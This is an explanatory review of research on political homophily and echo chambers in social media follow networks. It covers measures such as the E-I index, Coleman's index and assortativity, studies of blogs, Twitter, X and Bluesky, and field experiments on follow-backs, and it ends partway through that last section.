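# Homophily and echo chambers in political follow networks: user choice, exposure and recommendation

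## What homophily and echo chambers are, and how they are measured

On X (formerly Twitter), Bluesky and similar platforms, users choose accounts to follow, and those accounts' posts make up much of what they see. People mostly follow accounts that share their politics. Sociologists call this kind of pattern homophily, and have found it in friendships since the 1920s, when they first watched schoolchildren choose playmates. Online homophily attracts attention because people worry that users will hear only their own side.

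A user's follows may be politically one-sided because the user prefers like-minded accounts or seldom comes across any others. The platform also contributes by suggesting accounts and ranking posts, often based on earlier follows. Separating these influences requires a few terms and some simple arithmetic.

### The follow network and homophily

A follow network is a directed graph of accounts, with an arrow from each account to every account it follows. The direction matters because following usually needs no consent, so a senator may have a million followers and follow back only two hundred of them. Platforms differ in how much a user's feed depends on whom they follow. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of computational research, gives WeChat as an example of a platform where the feed consists largely of posts from a user's own contacts,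 with some advertising.

Homophily in such a network means that linked accounts are more alike than accounts paired at random. The standard review is *Birds of a Feather*, by McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001). It traces the word to a 1954 study by the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton, who separated status homophily (similarity in traits such as age, race and occupation) from value homophily (similarity in attitudes and beliefs). Political homophily seems to be value homophily, but McPherson and colleagues thought it unclear whether people sort by politics or by other traits that correlate with politics. Someone who follows other members of the same church, for example, may end up following mostly accounts from one political side without considering politics at all.

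The share of like-minded people a user would follow at random depends on group sizes. If 80% of a population votes for one party, about 80% of the people a supporter of that party follows at random will be like-minded. That figure is the user's baseline share. McPherson and colleagues call the similarity that group sizes alone would produce baseline homophily, and any similarity above it inbreeding homophily. Inbreeding homophily can be large offline. In one survey they cite, only 8% of American adults who named at least two confidants named one of another race, less than a seventh of the share expected from random choice.

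The excess can reflect whom people meet as well as whom they prefer, and McPherson and colleagues warn in a footnote against reading it as a measure of preference. *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network* (Kossinets and Watts, 2009) distinguishes the two sources. Choice homophily arises because people prefer similar others among those they meet, while induced homophily arises because the people they meet are already similar to them. Suppose a population splits evenly between two parties, but its members spend their time in hobby communities where 80% of the others happen to share their party. If they follow one another without regard to politics, 80% of their follows will be like-minded, which is 30 points above the baseline and entirely induced.

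The distinction is hard to apply in practice because people partly choose the settings that later limit their choices. A student may pick a university for the sort of people who go there, but the range of universities open to that student depended on earlier circumstances, which were shaped in turn by still earlier choices and circumstances. Kossinets and Watts conclude that only data recorded over time can begin to separate these effects. One way that past choices affect whom people meet later is triadic closure, the tendency to form a tie with a contact of one's contact.

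Usage of "homophily" varies. In the software manual *Measures of Network Segregation and Homophily*, Bojanowski (2023) uses "homophily" for an individual's tendency to connect with similar people and "segregation" for the pattern in the network, and notes that segregation can arise without homophily. In this report, "homophily" means the measured pattern, whatever produced it.

### Echo chambers and filter bubbles

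An echo chamber is a set of accounts that are densely linked, hold similar views and mostly hear from each other. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought the term into the debate about the internet. The definition covers both content, meaning what the members think and post, and structure, meaning how they are linked. Structural measures include the share of possible ties that exist, how often follows are returned, and how often two contacts of one user also follow each other.

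Dense connections and political uniformity do not always occur together. Local journalists who all follow one another form a dense, reciprocal group, yet they may vote for different parties. Ten thousand strangers who follow the same few partisan commentators, but not each other, hear very similar things without forming a dense group. In *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024) ran twenty automated Twitter accounts during the 2022 US midterm elections. Accounts that followed only the platform's suggestions landed in dense, reciprocal neighbourhoods. Judged by their links alone, these neighbourhoods would have looked like echo chambers, but they were politically less uniform than the networks of accounts that followed whomever their existing contacts retweeted.

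A filter bubble, a term from the activist Eli Pariser, forms when an algorithm's selection narrows what a user sees. The two kinds of algorithm that matter for follow networks are account recommenders, such as Twitter's "Who to Follow", which suggest accounts, and feed ranking, which selects and orders posts. An echo chamber can form without either, because users with a purely chronological feed can build one through their own choice of accounts to follow.

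*A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "echo chamber" to cover filter bubbles as well, reasoning that Sunstein's later work included algorithms. This is reasonable for a review of whether people are isolated, but awkward for studying who or what isolates them.

Their review also shows that findings depend heavily on the choice of measure. Of 129 studies, 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 gave mixed results and 26 found little or no support. Studies that measured homophily, mostly from platform records, tended to find echo chambers, while studies of the content people encounter tended not to, especially if they included television and newspapers. These findings need not conflict, since a person can follow almost nobody from the other party and still watch the evening news. Results can differ even between two networks on the same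 platform. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of Catalan parliamentarians who formed segregated communities in their network of Twitter relations, though not in their retweets. The number of studies for and against echo chambers is therefore weak evidence of how isolated people are.

### Three ways to put a number on it

The simplest common measure is the E-I index, which David Krackhardt and Robert Stern proposed in 1988. Count a user's external ties E (to the other group) and internal ties I (to the user's own):

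E-I = (E − I) / (E + I)

The index runs from −1, when all ties are inside the group, to +1, when all ties go outside it. If 90% of the accounts a user follows are like-minded, the user scores (10 − 90) / 100 = −0.8.

That user scores −0.8 in any population. Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025) point out in *Homophily in Complex Networks* that the formula ignores group sizes, so a score of 0 does not indicate random mixing. Where 90% of all accounts share the user's view, a user who followed accounts at random would also score −0.8.

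The sociologist James Coleman had dealt with the problem in 1958. Let H be the observed share of like-minded ties and w the baseline share. Coleman's index is

C = (H − w) / (1 − w)

The numerator is the excess of like-minded ties over chance, and the denominator is the largest excess possible. C is therefore 0 under random mixing and 1 when every tie is like-minded. It is negative when a user has fewer like-minded ties than expected by chance. For the user with 90% like-minded follows, C is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8 in an evenly split population and (0.9 − 0.8) / 0.2 = 0.5 in a population where 80% share the user's view.

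The index divides H minus w by 1 minus w because a group's size limits how far H can exceed w. Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2009), in *Identifying Sources of Racial Homophily in High School Friendship Networks*, illustrate this with two groups that make up 95% and 5% of a population, each with 96% of its friendships inside the group. The large group is one percentage point above its baseline, out of a possible five, so its index is 0.2. The small group is 91 points above its baseline, out of a possible 95, so its index is about 0.96.

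Coleman's index gives one number per group. For a whole network, researchers often use the assortativity coefficient that the physicist Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defined:

r = (S − R) / (1 − R), with R = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …

S is the share of all links that join two accounts of the same group. In a follow network, a₁ is the share of links that start in group 1 and b₁ the share that end there, so R is the share of same-group links one would expect if starting points and end points were matched at random. Again, r is 0 under random mixing and 1 when no link crosses between groups. Its minimum depends on the number of groups, which matters for interpreting negative values in a country with many parties. With two equal groups, r can fall to −1. With four, three quarters of random links already cross group lines, so a network in which every link crosses is closer to random and its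 r is only −1/3.

The table works the three measures out for four imaginary two-party networks in which every account follows the same number of others.

| Population and behaviour | E-I index | Coleman, larger or first group | Coleman, other group | Assortativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50; both groups follow 90% own side | −0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80/20; everyone follows at random | −0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
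| 80/20; majority follows 90% own side, minority 60% | −0.68 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80/20; majority follows 95% own side, minority 40% | −0.68 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

In the row for random following, the E-I index is −0.36 even though there is no homophily. *Are we always in strife?* (2022), a study of Australian Twitter, describes a value of 0 on either measure as a balance between internal and external links. This is true of the E-I index but not of assortativity, which is 0 in this network although 68% of the links are internal. The last two rows have the same E-I index but very different majorities and minorities, which a single figure for the network cannot show. Saxena and colleagues list this limitation among the weaknesses of assortativity, along with distortion when groups differ greatly in size.

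One of the corrected versions of the E-I index is the adaptive E-I index in *Separating Polarization from Noise* (2021), which replaces counts of links with densities (the number of links divided by the number possible). *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) reports it alongside Coleman's index. The adaptive index reverses the sign of the original, so a high value means more concentration inside groups, and anyone comparing studies has to check which direction the scale runs.

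Researchers using these formulas still have to choose a baseline population, which could be the country, the platform, or only the accounts that post about politics. Popularity also matters, because if one party has most of the famous accounts, a user who follows accounts at random in proportion to their fame will follow a different mix of parties from one who picks every account with equal probability. Newman's coefficient accounts for popularity through the b terms, but Coleman's index in its usual form does not. *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks* (Luan, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) accounts for it by comparing the real network with simulated ones, in which the links are reshuffled at random but each account keeps the same number of links.

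### Meeting an account and choosing to follow it

Better measurement still does not separate choice from circumstance. For that one needs an identity that is almost too simple to write down:

chance of a follow = chance of meeting the account × chance of following it once met

"Meeting" an account means coming across it in any way, including through a repost, a search, a platform suggestion or a friend's mention. Nobody follows an account without meeting it in this sense, so the identity always holds.

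Suppose a user meets 90 co-partisans (accounts that support the user's own party) and 10 counter-partisans (accounts that support the opposing one), and follows 10% of the co-partisans and 5% of the counter-partisans. On average, the user follows 9 co-partisans and 0.5 counter-partisans, so 95% of the follows are co-partisan. If the user had met 50 of each and followed them at the same rates, the averages would have been 5 and 2.5, and 67% of the follows would have been co-partisan.

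Starting from an even split, the user's preference alone raises the co-partisan share by 17 points, to 67%. Meeting mostly co-partisans, with no preference between the parties, raises it by 40 points, to 90%. Together they raise it by 45 points, to 95%. The percentage of homophily attributed to choice therefore depends on the order in which the causes are added, because preference adds 17 points if it is counted first and 5 if it is counted second. Order doesn't matter with odds, because the two effects multiply. The user meets co-partisans at odds of 9 to 1 and is twice as likely to follow one once met, so the final odds are 9 × 2, or 18 to 1.

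The chance that a user follows an account after encountering it may reflect humour, region or religion as much as party, and the chance of encountering it may reflect whom the user followed earlier. Wang and colleagues make a related point about recommender systems, where ordinary usage logs don't separate what the system shows from what the user likes.

Economists have tried to estimate the two factors from networks that have already formed. Currarini and colleagues did so for friendships in American high schools, using a model in which students befriend everyone they meet and decide only when to stop meeting people. They estimated that a friend of another race was worth about 65 to 85% as much to a student as a friend of the same race, and the figures were fairly similar across groups. Meeting patterns differed far more, as white students met others almost in proportion to each group's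 numbers, while the parameter for skewed meeting was nearly six times as large for Asian and Black students.

The inference assumes that students turn nobody down. If meetings were even and everyone accepted everyone, a surplus of own-race friends in one group would require a deficit in another. All groups tended to show a surplus, so meetings must have been uneven. That argument fails on a follow network because users pass over most of the accounts they see and can follow an account without its owner following back. Both parties can therefore have a surplus of like-minded follows even when meetings are even. The more direct way to separate the factors on such a network is to control experimentally which accounts people meet.

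### Three things people mean by "bias"

The word "bias" appears often in this literature with at least three meanings, and switching between them within an argument leads to mistakes.

In network sociology, "bias" usually means a departure from random mixing. McPherson and colleagues use the word this way, without implying blame. For example, a network of chess players who follow other chess players is heavily biased in this sense.

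A recommender is biased toward the like-minded, in the narrower sense useful here, if it suggests a larger share of like-minded accounts than users would pick under equal exposure. The user in the example above would pick 67% co-partisans under equal exposure, so suggestions that are 90% co-partisan are biased, even if they match the user's existing follows perfectly. A strongly homophilous network doesn't prove this kind of bias, since users could have built the network without any suggestions.

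Bias can also mean unfair treatment of a group. Saxena and colleagues warn that algorithms working on strongly homophilous networks can favour the majority group or restrict some people's access to information. A recommender that hardly ever suggested members of a small party would be unfair to them, even if it made no user's list more one-sided.

### How researchers assign a political leaning

Every measure above requires a label for each account, but most accounts do not come with one. Researchers infer the label from whom the account follows, what it posts or shares, or what its owner says in the profile.

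Self-description is the most direct measure of a user's politics, but it covers only people who announce their politics, and they are probably more partisan than other users. Asking users about their contacts can overstate similarity, because people tend to assume that their friends agree with them. McPherson and colleagues attribute much of the apparent similarity of values among friends to this mistake.

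Estimating people's leanings from what they share covers more accounts. Luan and colleagues used the sentiment of posts in two data sets from Reddit and Twitter, and fact-checked links in a third, a Twitter follow network around topics such as abortion and gun control. In all three, users' contacts held more similar opinions than in the reshuffled networks, most strongly where the ties were follows. In the follow network, leaning came from the links people posted and ties from the accounts they followed, so the method does not guarantee the result. The two measures are not fully independent, however, because people often share what they see from the accounts they follow.

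Follows are the most convenient source of labels because nearly every account has some, but they make a measure of homophily in follows circular. Suppose users with no political views each follow three politicians, choosing the party by coin toss every time, and a researcher labels each user by the party they followed most. A quarter of the users will have followed three politicians of one party and the rest will have split two to one, so on average 75% of follows will match the user's label. In an evenly split field, the labelling alone therefore produces a Coleman index of 0.5, the same as for the 90% user in the 80/20 population. With a hundred coin tosses per user, the share of matching follows falls to about 54%, so the artefact is worst for people who follow few political accounts.

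A subtler version of this problem does not shrink with more data. Many methods place accounts on a political scale using an embedding, a list of numbers for each account, learned so that linked or similar accounts lie close together. If the same links are then used to measure homophily, linked accounts will look politically similar because the method put them near each other, and a division by language or region can be mistaken for one by ideology. Luan and colleagues complain that most empirical work relies on stand-ins like this, such as which sources users follow in common, without checking how close the users' actual opinions are. One partial remedy is to label users by some of their follows, such as those of politicians, and measure homophily only on the others. This removes the circularity, but a regional or linguistic divide that runs through both sets of follows would still affect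 the result. Labels from outside the network, such as party registration or survey answers, avoid both problems, but only for the accounts that researchers can match to them.

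## How like-minded political link and follow networks are

Political blogs were easy to label without analysing the link network, because web directories already listed them as liberal or conservative. Adamic and Glance (2005), in *The Political Blogosphere and the 2004 U.S. Election*, started from such directories and collected 1,494 American blogs, 759 liberal and 735 conservative. They labelled popular blogs missing from the directories by hand, after reading their posts and links. In February 2005 they downloaded the blogs' front pages, obtained usable copies of 1,335, and recorded the links between blogs. Of these links, 91% went to a blog on the same political side.

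The E-I index is (9 − 91) / 100 = −0.82. Since the two sides were almost equal in number, random linking would have kept about half of the links within the same side, so Coleman's index is (0.91 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.82. The sample may exaggerate the division a little, because Adamic and Glance left out libertarian, independent and moderate blogs, though these were far fewer.

Most of the links came from blogrolls, which were sidebar lists of a blogger's favourite blogs. Bloggers added these links by hand, without a personalised recommender. Adamic and Glance looked for links that hosting services insert automatically and found none in their sample. Strong political homophily can thus arise without a recommender. Exposure may also have contributed alongside preference, because a blogger who found new blogs through the blogrolls of favourite ones would have come across mostly like-minded blogs.

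Conservative blogs linked somewhat more than liberal ones, with 84% linking to at least one other blog, against 74% of liberal blogs. The difference was larger among the 20 most-cited blogs on each side, whose posts Adamic and Glance followed from late August to mid-November 2004. The conservative blogs cited one another 2,110 times in 10,414 posts, and the liberal blogs 1,511 times in 12,470. The conservatives also cited the other side more often (312 times, against 247), so the two groups were about equally insular, with 87% of the conservatives' citations and 86% of the liberals' going to their own side. When links to political blogs were excluded, conservative blogs overlapped with one another in the pages they cited about as much as liberal blogs did.

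The same 40 blogs show how far the result depends on what counts as a tie:

| What counts as a tie among the 40 blogs | Ties in total | Ties that cross sides |
|---|---|---|
| One blog cites another at least once | 706 | 30% |
| Every post that cites another blog | 4,180 | 13% |
| Two blogs cite each other at least five times each | 68 | 4% |
| As above, with at least 25 citations between them | 35 | 0% |

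Bloggers on opposite sides often knew of each other and sometimes cited each other, but almost never kept up a regular exchange. (Adamic and Glance give 15% for the second row, but their counts come to 13%.)

In many of their links to the other side, leading political bloggers attacked a straw man. In others, they responded to what their opponents had written, sometimes in agreement. They did not link more to their own side over time, contrary to the fear that people with more choice would gradually stop reading their opponents.

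### Follow networks on Twitter

Twitter allowed researchers to study ordinary users as well as bloggers. In *Echo Chamber or Public Sphere?*, Colleoni, Rozza and Arvidsson (2014) used the complete follow network from 2009, which had over 40 million accounts and 1.47 billion ties. They trained a classifier to recognise Democratic and Republican tweets, and used it to label 782,371 users as Democrats and 72,302 as Republicans. Among these users, 80% of follows connected users with the same label, compared with an average of 77% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

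These figures give a Coleman-style index of (0.80 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77) = 0.13, far below the 0.82 for blogs, even though the raw shares are only 11 points apart. Random labeling errors probably explain some of the gap, because they make two groups look more mixed than they are. The classifier mislabeled the party of about one tweet in five, and a single political tweet was enough to label a user.

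The results by party need more caution. Colleoni and colleagues report that Democrats were more like-minded than chance (88% of their follows, against an expected 79%) and Republicans less (24%, against an expected 63%). The expected figure for Republicans is hard to accept, because they also report that a user was about six times as likely to follow a Democrat as a Republican, whatever the user's politics. A Republican who followed at random would then have about 14% like-minded follows, well below the observed 24%. Republicans also made up a larger share of Republicans' follows than of Democrats' follows (24% against 12%), a comparison that needs no baseline.

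Colleoni and colleagues then looked only at users who followed an official party account, and the pattern reversed. Republicans now had 94% like-minded follows and Democrats 44%. The researchers suggest that Republican activists formed a tighter political organisation, while liberals outside organised politics shared a stronger common identity. Group size could also explain the reversal, because the larger group looked more like-minded in both cases. Democrats outnumbered Republicans by eleven to one when users were labelled by their tweets, while Republicans outnumbered Democrats by five to one among followers of party accounts.

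Their comparison of one-way and reciprocated ties holds up better. They found that homophily, relative to chance, was 16.1% higher among ties where both users followed each other. In the underlying figures, Republicans were 9 points more likely than Democrats to follow a Republican when the follow was one-way, and 14 points more likely when it was mutual. One-way follows often go to news sources and well-known people, whereas mutual follows are more often social, and personal networks tend to be more politically uniform.

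A user's leaning can also be measured on a scale rather than by party. Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2021), in *The echo chamber effect on social media*, scored Twitter users by the news outlets they linked to, in data sets on abortion, gun control and Obamacare. Each user's score correlated strongly with the average score of the accounts they followed, and users fell into opposing clusters. The researchers then simulated news spreading along the follow links with some probability at each step. It reached mainly users who leaned the same way as the user who started it.

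On Reddit and Gab, a lightly moderated platform popular with the far right, the simulated news by contrast reached much the same audience whoever started it. That audience was on the left on Reddit and on the right on Gab. Neither platform has separate echo chambers by a measure that compares users with others on the same platform, but Cinelli and colleagues note that each may be a single large one. The comparison between platforms is imperfect because they used follows on Twitter, replies on Reddit, and comments under the same post on Gab. People reply to posts they dislike more readily than they follow the people who wrote them.

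Even on Twitter, partisan clusters were not closed to opposing views. In *Social Media, Echo Chambers, and Political Polarization* (2020), the political scientist Pablo Barberá reviews the field, including his own measurements. Close to 75% of retweets on political topics connected users with similar views. Yet in a sample of users more interested in politics than most, 33% of the tweets they could have seen came from the other side of the political divide.

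### Users who follow little or no politics

Most Twitter users did not follow politics closely. In *Most users do not follow political elites on Twitter*, Wojcieszak, Casas and colleagues (2022) checked whether 1,437,774 randomly sampled users followed any of 2,624 American politicians, pundits and news organisations, including Donald Trump, Joe Biden, Fox News and MSNBC. They found that 59.6% of the users followed none of them, and only 23% followed three or more. By comparison, 70.7% followed at least one of 1,000 listed celebrities.

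Users who did follow political accounts mostly followed like-minded ones. Wojcieszak and colleagues could estimate an ideology for 180,203 users, and excluded moderates among both users and elites. Among the rest, 89.5% of liberals' follows and 88.5% of conservatives' follows were like-minded.

The two sides' similar shares of like-minded follows are misleading because their baselines differ. Without the moderates, the list held 1,213 liberal accounts and 506 conservative ones, mainly because liberal pundits outnumbered conservative pundits by 969 to 265. A liberal who picked accounts from it at random would have 71% like-minded follows, and a conservative 29%. Coleman's index, which adjusts for these baselines, is 0.64 for liberals and 0.84 for conservatives. These values assume that users are equally likely to come across every account on the list, which is plainly untrue because it runs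 from presidents to minor columnists, so the true difference could be smaller or larger.

The 90% figure is also partly circular, because the ideology scores were based on whom users followed. A user who followed both sides evenly would get a middling score and be excluded as a moderate. However, Wojcieszak and colleagues found similar results when they assigned moderates to the nearer side.

Eady, Nagler and colleagues (2019), in *How Many People Live in Political Bubbles on Social Media?*, took people's politics from a survey instead. They matched its 1,496 American respondents to their Twitter accounts and to the 642,345 accounts they followed. More than a third of the respondents followed no media account, and more than half followed no political account. Among those who followed media accounts, when the follows of the most liberal and most conservative respondents are plotted as two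 curves on a left-right scale, the areas under the curves overlap by 51%.

The same data show much greater isolation in *How Many People Live in Echo Chambers on Social Media?* (2020), from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), where several of the researchers worked. The researchers counted liberals as living in a bubble if less than 5% of the media accounts they followed were at least as far right as Fox News, and conservatives if less than 5% were at least as far left as MSNBC. By this definition, 84% of the most liberal fifth and 78% of the most conservative fifth lived in a bubble.

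Both numbers can be right because liberals and conservatives share mainstream outlets in the middle of the scale but seldom follow each other's partisan ones. The 51% is evidence that the two sides have some news in common, but not that they hear each other's arguments. Short follow lists also inflate the second number. If each media account a user follows has a 10% chance of being an opposing outlet, a user who follows only three has a 73% chance of following no opposing outlet. Only 18% of respondents followed more than ten media accounts.

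The overlap was smaller in the politicians that respondents followed. Those at the two ends of the spectrum mostly followed politicians to the left of Hillary Clinton or to the right of Donald Trump. Eady and colleagues conclude that their data do not support a strict definition of echo chambers, in which the two sides have entirely separate news sources. That conclusion fits the media respondents followed, but the two sides were closer to separate in the politicians they followed.

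### Bluesky, X and the choice of platform

None of these measurements account for how people choose platforms. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 led users to leave in several waves, and Bluesky was one of their main destinations. Bluesky grew from three million users at its public launch in February 2024 to 25.9 million that December, according to *Who Belongs Together?* (2026), a study of the lists of accounts that Bluesky users recommend to newcomers.

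Bluesky leaned left from early on. Nogara, Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky*, recorded activity from January to March 2024. They scored the political leaning of every user who had posted at least five links to news sites with a known political rating. Of these users, 74.6% leaned left, 18.2% were in the centre and 7.2% leaned right.

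When centrists are excluded, 91% of the remaining Bluesky users lean left. A left-leaning user who followed them at random would therefore have 91% like-minded follows, the same share as among the bloggers of 2005, and the same E-I index of −0.82. But the bloggers were evenly divided between left and right, so their Coleman index was 0.82, while the Bluesky user's would be 0. The Bluesky user could have hardly any conservatives in their feed without ever having avoided following one.

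A right-leaning user who followed at random would have only 9% like-minded follows. If both users were twice as likely to follow a like-minded account as an opposing one when they came across it, their networks would still be very different because left-leaning accounts are in the majority. The left-leaning user's share of like-minded follows would rise from 91% to 95%, and the right-leaning user's from 9% to 16%. Right-leaning users would have to be ten times as likely to follow their own side for even half of their follows to be like-minded.

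In these figures, "left-leaning" means anyone whose average was below zero on Nogara and colleagues' scale, which runs from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right). In the five largest communities, the typical user scored between −0.67 and −1, which corresponds to outlets slightly left of centre. The sample consists of people who post news links, and it predates most of Bluesky's growth.

Later samples are no more balanced. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky*, which covers December 2024 to May 2025, classifies 82% of the nearly one million users in its network of reposts about the Trump administration as opponents of Trump, 17% as neutral and 1% as supporters. *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses* (2026) cites another sample in which 87.6% of users expressed opposition to Trump and 8.8% expressed support. The exact share of supporters is uncertain because a language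 model assigned the labels in the larger sample and the researchers only spot-checked them. But on all these estimates, Trump supporters are a small minority on Bluesky.

Measures of homophily can disagree in such a population. In the same repost network, Coleman's index was 0.82 for Trump's opponents, which suggests strong homophily, but the assortativity coefficient was only 0.08, which suggests almost none. This is probably because Trump's opponents wrote most of the reposted posts, and only assortativity allows for such differences in popularity. Coleman's index for Trump's supporters was just 0.07, so by this measure they did not form a tight group.

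The divisions that did exist among these users were often not between parties. When the researchers grouped users only by who reposted whom, those discussing the Trump administration split into three communities with few links between them. Opponents of Trump made up at least 78% of each community.

X, by contrast, had a more even split between left- and right-leaning users in 2024 than Twitter had in 2020. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared the news links people shared on six platforms around the US elections of those years. On Twitter, later X, the share of links to left-wing sites fell from 16% to 10%, and to left-of-centre sites from 48% to 34%, while links to right-leaning sites increased. The baseline share has therefore fallen for left-leaning users who stayed and risen for right-leaning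 ones.

Di Martino and colleagues attribute the change to platform sorting, meaning that users increasingly choose platforms whose politics match their own. The combined users of X and Bluesky in 2024 resemble Twitter's users in 2020. The news sites that drew the most engagement on Twitter in 2020 were also closer to Bluesky's in 2024 than to X's. Users who stayed on Twitter throughout changed their leaning little on average, which suggests that the mix of users changed rather than their views. This is good circumstantial evidence, but the researchers compared the combined platforms with Twitter only visually and did not follow individuals from one platform to another.

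Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, looked for Bluesky accounts belonging to 276,431 academics on Twitter and found that 18% had opened one by December 2024. The rate ranged from 13% in medicine and health to 31% in the arts and humanities. Academics who had tweeted about affirmative action, artificial intelligence or Twitter itself were more likely to join, and those who had tweeted about economic growth were less likely. This is indirect evidence of political sorting, because the researchers measured the topics people tweeted about and not their political positions.

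Contacts also influenced who joined Bluesky. After a Brazilian court suspended X in August 2024, many Brazilian academics joined Bluesky, and Quelle and colleagues found that academics elsewhere were more likely to join if they had Brazilian contacts on Twitter. In a separate analysis that matched similar users, an academic's chance of joining roughly doubled within a day of a contact's move and fell back within a week. Simply comparing people with and without contacts on Bluesky would have overstated the influence about tenfold, because similar people tend to move at similar times. Even so, some people joined a left-leaning platform because their contacts had gone there, and not only because they liked its politics.

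By early 2025, fewer than a fifth of the academics who had joined Bluesky had deleted their X account. Someone who follows almost only left-leaning accounts on Bluesky may still follow a more mixed set on X, which a study of either platform alone would not show.

### Networks outside the United States

Most of this evidence comes from the United States, where the two-party system makes like-mindedness unusually easy to define. Colleoni and colleagues cite studies that found Twitter users segregated by party during both the 2009 German election and the 2010 British election. On Bluesky, Nogara and colleagues found a large German-language community that also leaned left.

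*How do recommender systems learn political opinions?* (2026) uses a data set of French Twitter users from 2019, whose political positions researchers had inferred from the accounts they followed and calibrated with a survey of experts on political parties. The two political dimensions that did most to explain the follow network were left-right position and hostility to elites and institutions. A left-wing and a right-wing user who both distrust the establishment are far apart on the first dimension but close together on the second. Whether a follow between them counts as cross-cutting or like-minded therefore depends on which dimension a study measures.

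### Why the estimates differ

The kind of tie matters. People may follow an account out of agreement, curiosity or professional duty, while a retweet without comment usually endorses the message. Wojcieszak and colleagues compared following and sharing for the same users. About 90% of the political accounts that users followed were on their own side, as were 93% of the political tweets they shared. Liberals and conservatives followed almost equally one-sided sets of accounts, but liberals shared ten tweets from their own side for each one from the other, while conservatives shared twenty.

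Shares of opposing tweets were also often hostile. Users added a comment to about a third of the opposing tweets they shared, and 63% of those comments were negative. They added a comment to fewer than a tenth of the tweets they shared from their own side. Counting every share as a friendly tie therefore understates how divided users are.

Counting mentions can even reverse the result. Adamic and Glance counted about 8,000 mentions each of George W. Bush and John Kerry in the 40 leading blogs of 2004. Right-leaning bloggers made 59% of the mentions of Kerry, and left-leaning bloggers made 53% of the mentions of Bush. If each mention counts as a tie to the candidate, both groups have an E-I index of about +0.1, meaning slightly more ties to the opponent than to their own candidate. In the same posts, 87% of these bloggers' citations of one another went to their own side.

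Results also depend on whether one counts people or activity. Wojcieszak and colleagues could estimate the ideology of 13% of the users in their sample, and those users made 86% of all shares of political accounts. A study that starts from political hashtags or retweets will sample mainly these users. Barberá's review suggests that such a highly active minority creates much of the impression that social media are polarised. Most users in a random sample will follow no political accounts, so a partisan E-I index cannot be calculated for them.

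The choice of which accounts to count matters as much as the choice of users. Someone who follows 200 accounts, ten of them political and nine of those co-partisan, scores −0.8 when only political follows are counted. This score leaves out the other 190 accounts, which may not be neutral. In the survey by Eady and colleagues, the ordinary people respondents followed were more divided by ideology than the media accounts were.

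## What experiments show about users' own choices of whom to follow

### Why a snapshot of a network cannot reveal preference

Two users who follow each other and vote for the same party may have chosen each other for their politics, met in a place where most people vote that way, or disagreed at first until one persuaded the other. A researcher who downloads the follow network afterwards sees the same link between two like-minded accounts in all three cases.

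Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with a question parents ask, "If your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian might say yes because Joey's example inspires him, because they became friends through a shared taste for thrills, or because they are both on a collapsing bridge. Stopping Joey would keep Ian from jumping only if Joey influences him.

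Shalizi and Thomas prove that data recorded over time, even if they show who changed first, generally cannot separate influence from the choice of similar contacts when people choose contacts by an unrecorded trait that also affects their behaviour. Suppose the trait is distrust of government and Ann follows Ben. Ben's posts in March are evidence of how distrustful he is. Because people tend to follow others with a similar level of distrust, the posts are also evidence of how distrustful Ann is, and so of what she will post in April. Ben's earlier posts therefore predict Ann's later ones even if she never reads them. Adjusting for Ann's own posts in March doesn't solve this, because they are only partial evidence of her distrust.

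Some researchers had hoped to detect influence from one-way ties, reasoning that if Ann names Ben as a friend and Ben does not name Ann, influence should run mainly from Ben to Ann. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people who did not influence one another. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the usual regression still showed the lopsided pattern that real influence would produce.

They aimed the argument mainly at studies of influence, such as the claim that obesity spreads between friends, but it also applies in reverse. If people follow others for reasons other than politics and gradually adopt their views, the network will look as if they had chosen whom to follow by politics.

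Recording more traits helps, but bias can remain. One study that Shalizi and Thomas discuss matched users of an instant-messaging service on 46 characteristics, and an unrecorded 47th could still have biased the result. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats shared surroundings as a separate source of similarity, and says existing network data are highly unlikely to include enough traits to rule out such bias. Experimenters can avoid most of these difficulties by randomly assigning who meets whom.

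### Following back a stranger

Mosleh, Martel and colleagues reported an experiment of this kind in *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment* (2021). They built eight Twitter accounts that looked like ordinary people and had identical descriptions, except for the party each supported and how strongly. The strongly partisan accounts had a presidential candidate's name in their profile name and a matching background image. All eight retweeted posts from their own side.

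The researchers then looked for users who had retweeted MSNBC or Fox News, and inferred each user's party from the news sites the user shared. They grouped similar users and, within each group, randomly assigned an account to follow each user. Each user could then choose whether to follow that account back.

The researchers fixed the chance that a user would encounter an account and measured the chance that the user would follow it after encountering it. Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back a co-partisan as a counter-partisan. The gap was 9.3 percentage points, which implies rates of roughly 14% and 5%. If a user encountered equal numbers of both and followed them at these rates, about 75% of the accounts they followed would be like-minded. In an evenly split population, that is a Coleman index of 0.5.

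Mosleh and colleagues had planned to follow 6,000 users over two weeks, but Twitter stopped their accounts from following anyone new after two days, when they had reached 842. That sample was large enough to establish that users favoured their own side, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 13.5 points, but too small to show that the two parties are alike. Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly in how much they favoured their own side, but the interval for the difference ran from −7 to +10 points, so the true difference could be as large as the overall effect. Three larger American experiments have now also found no significant difference between the parties in follow-backs, which makes the finding more believable.

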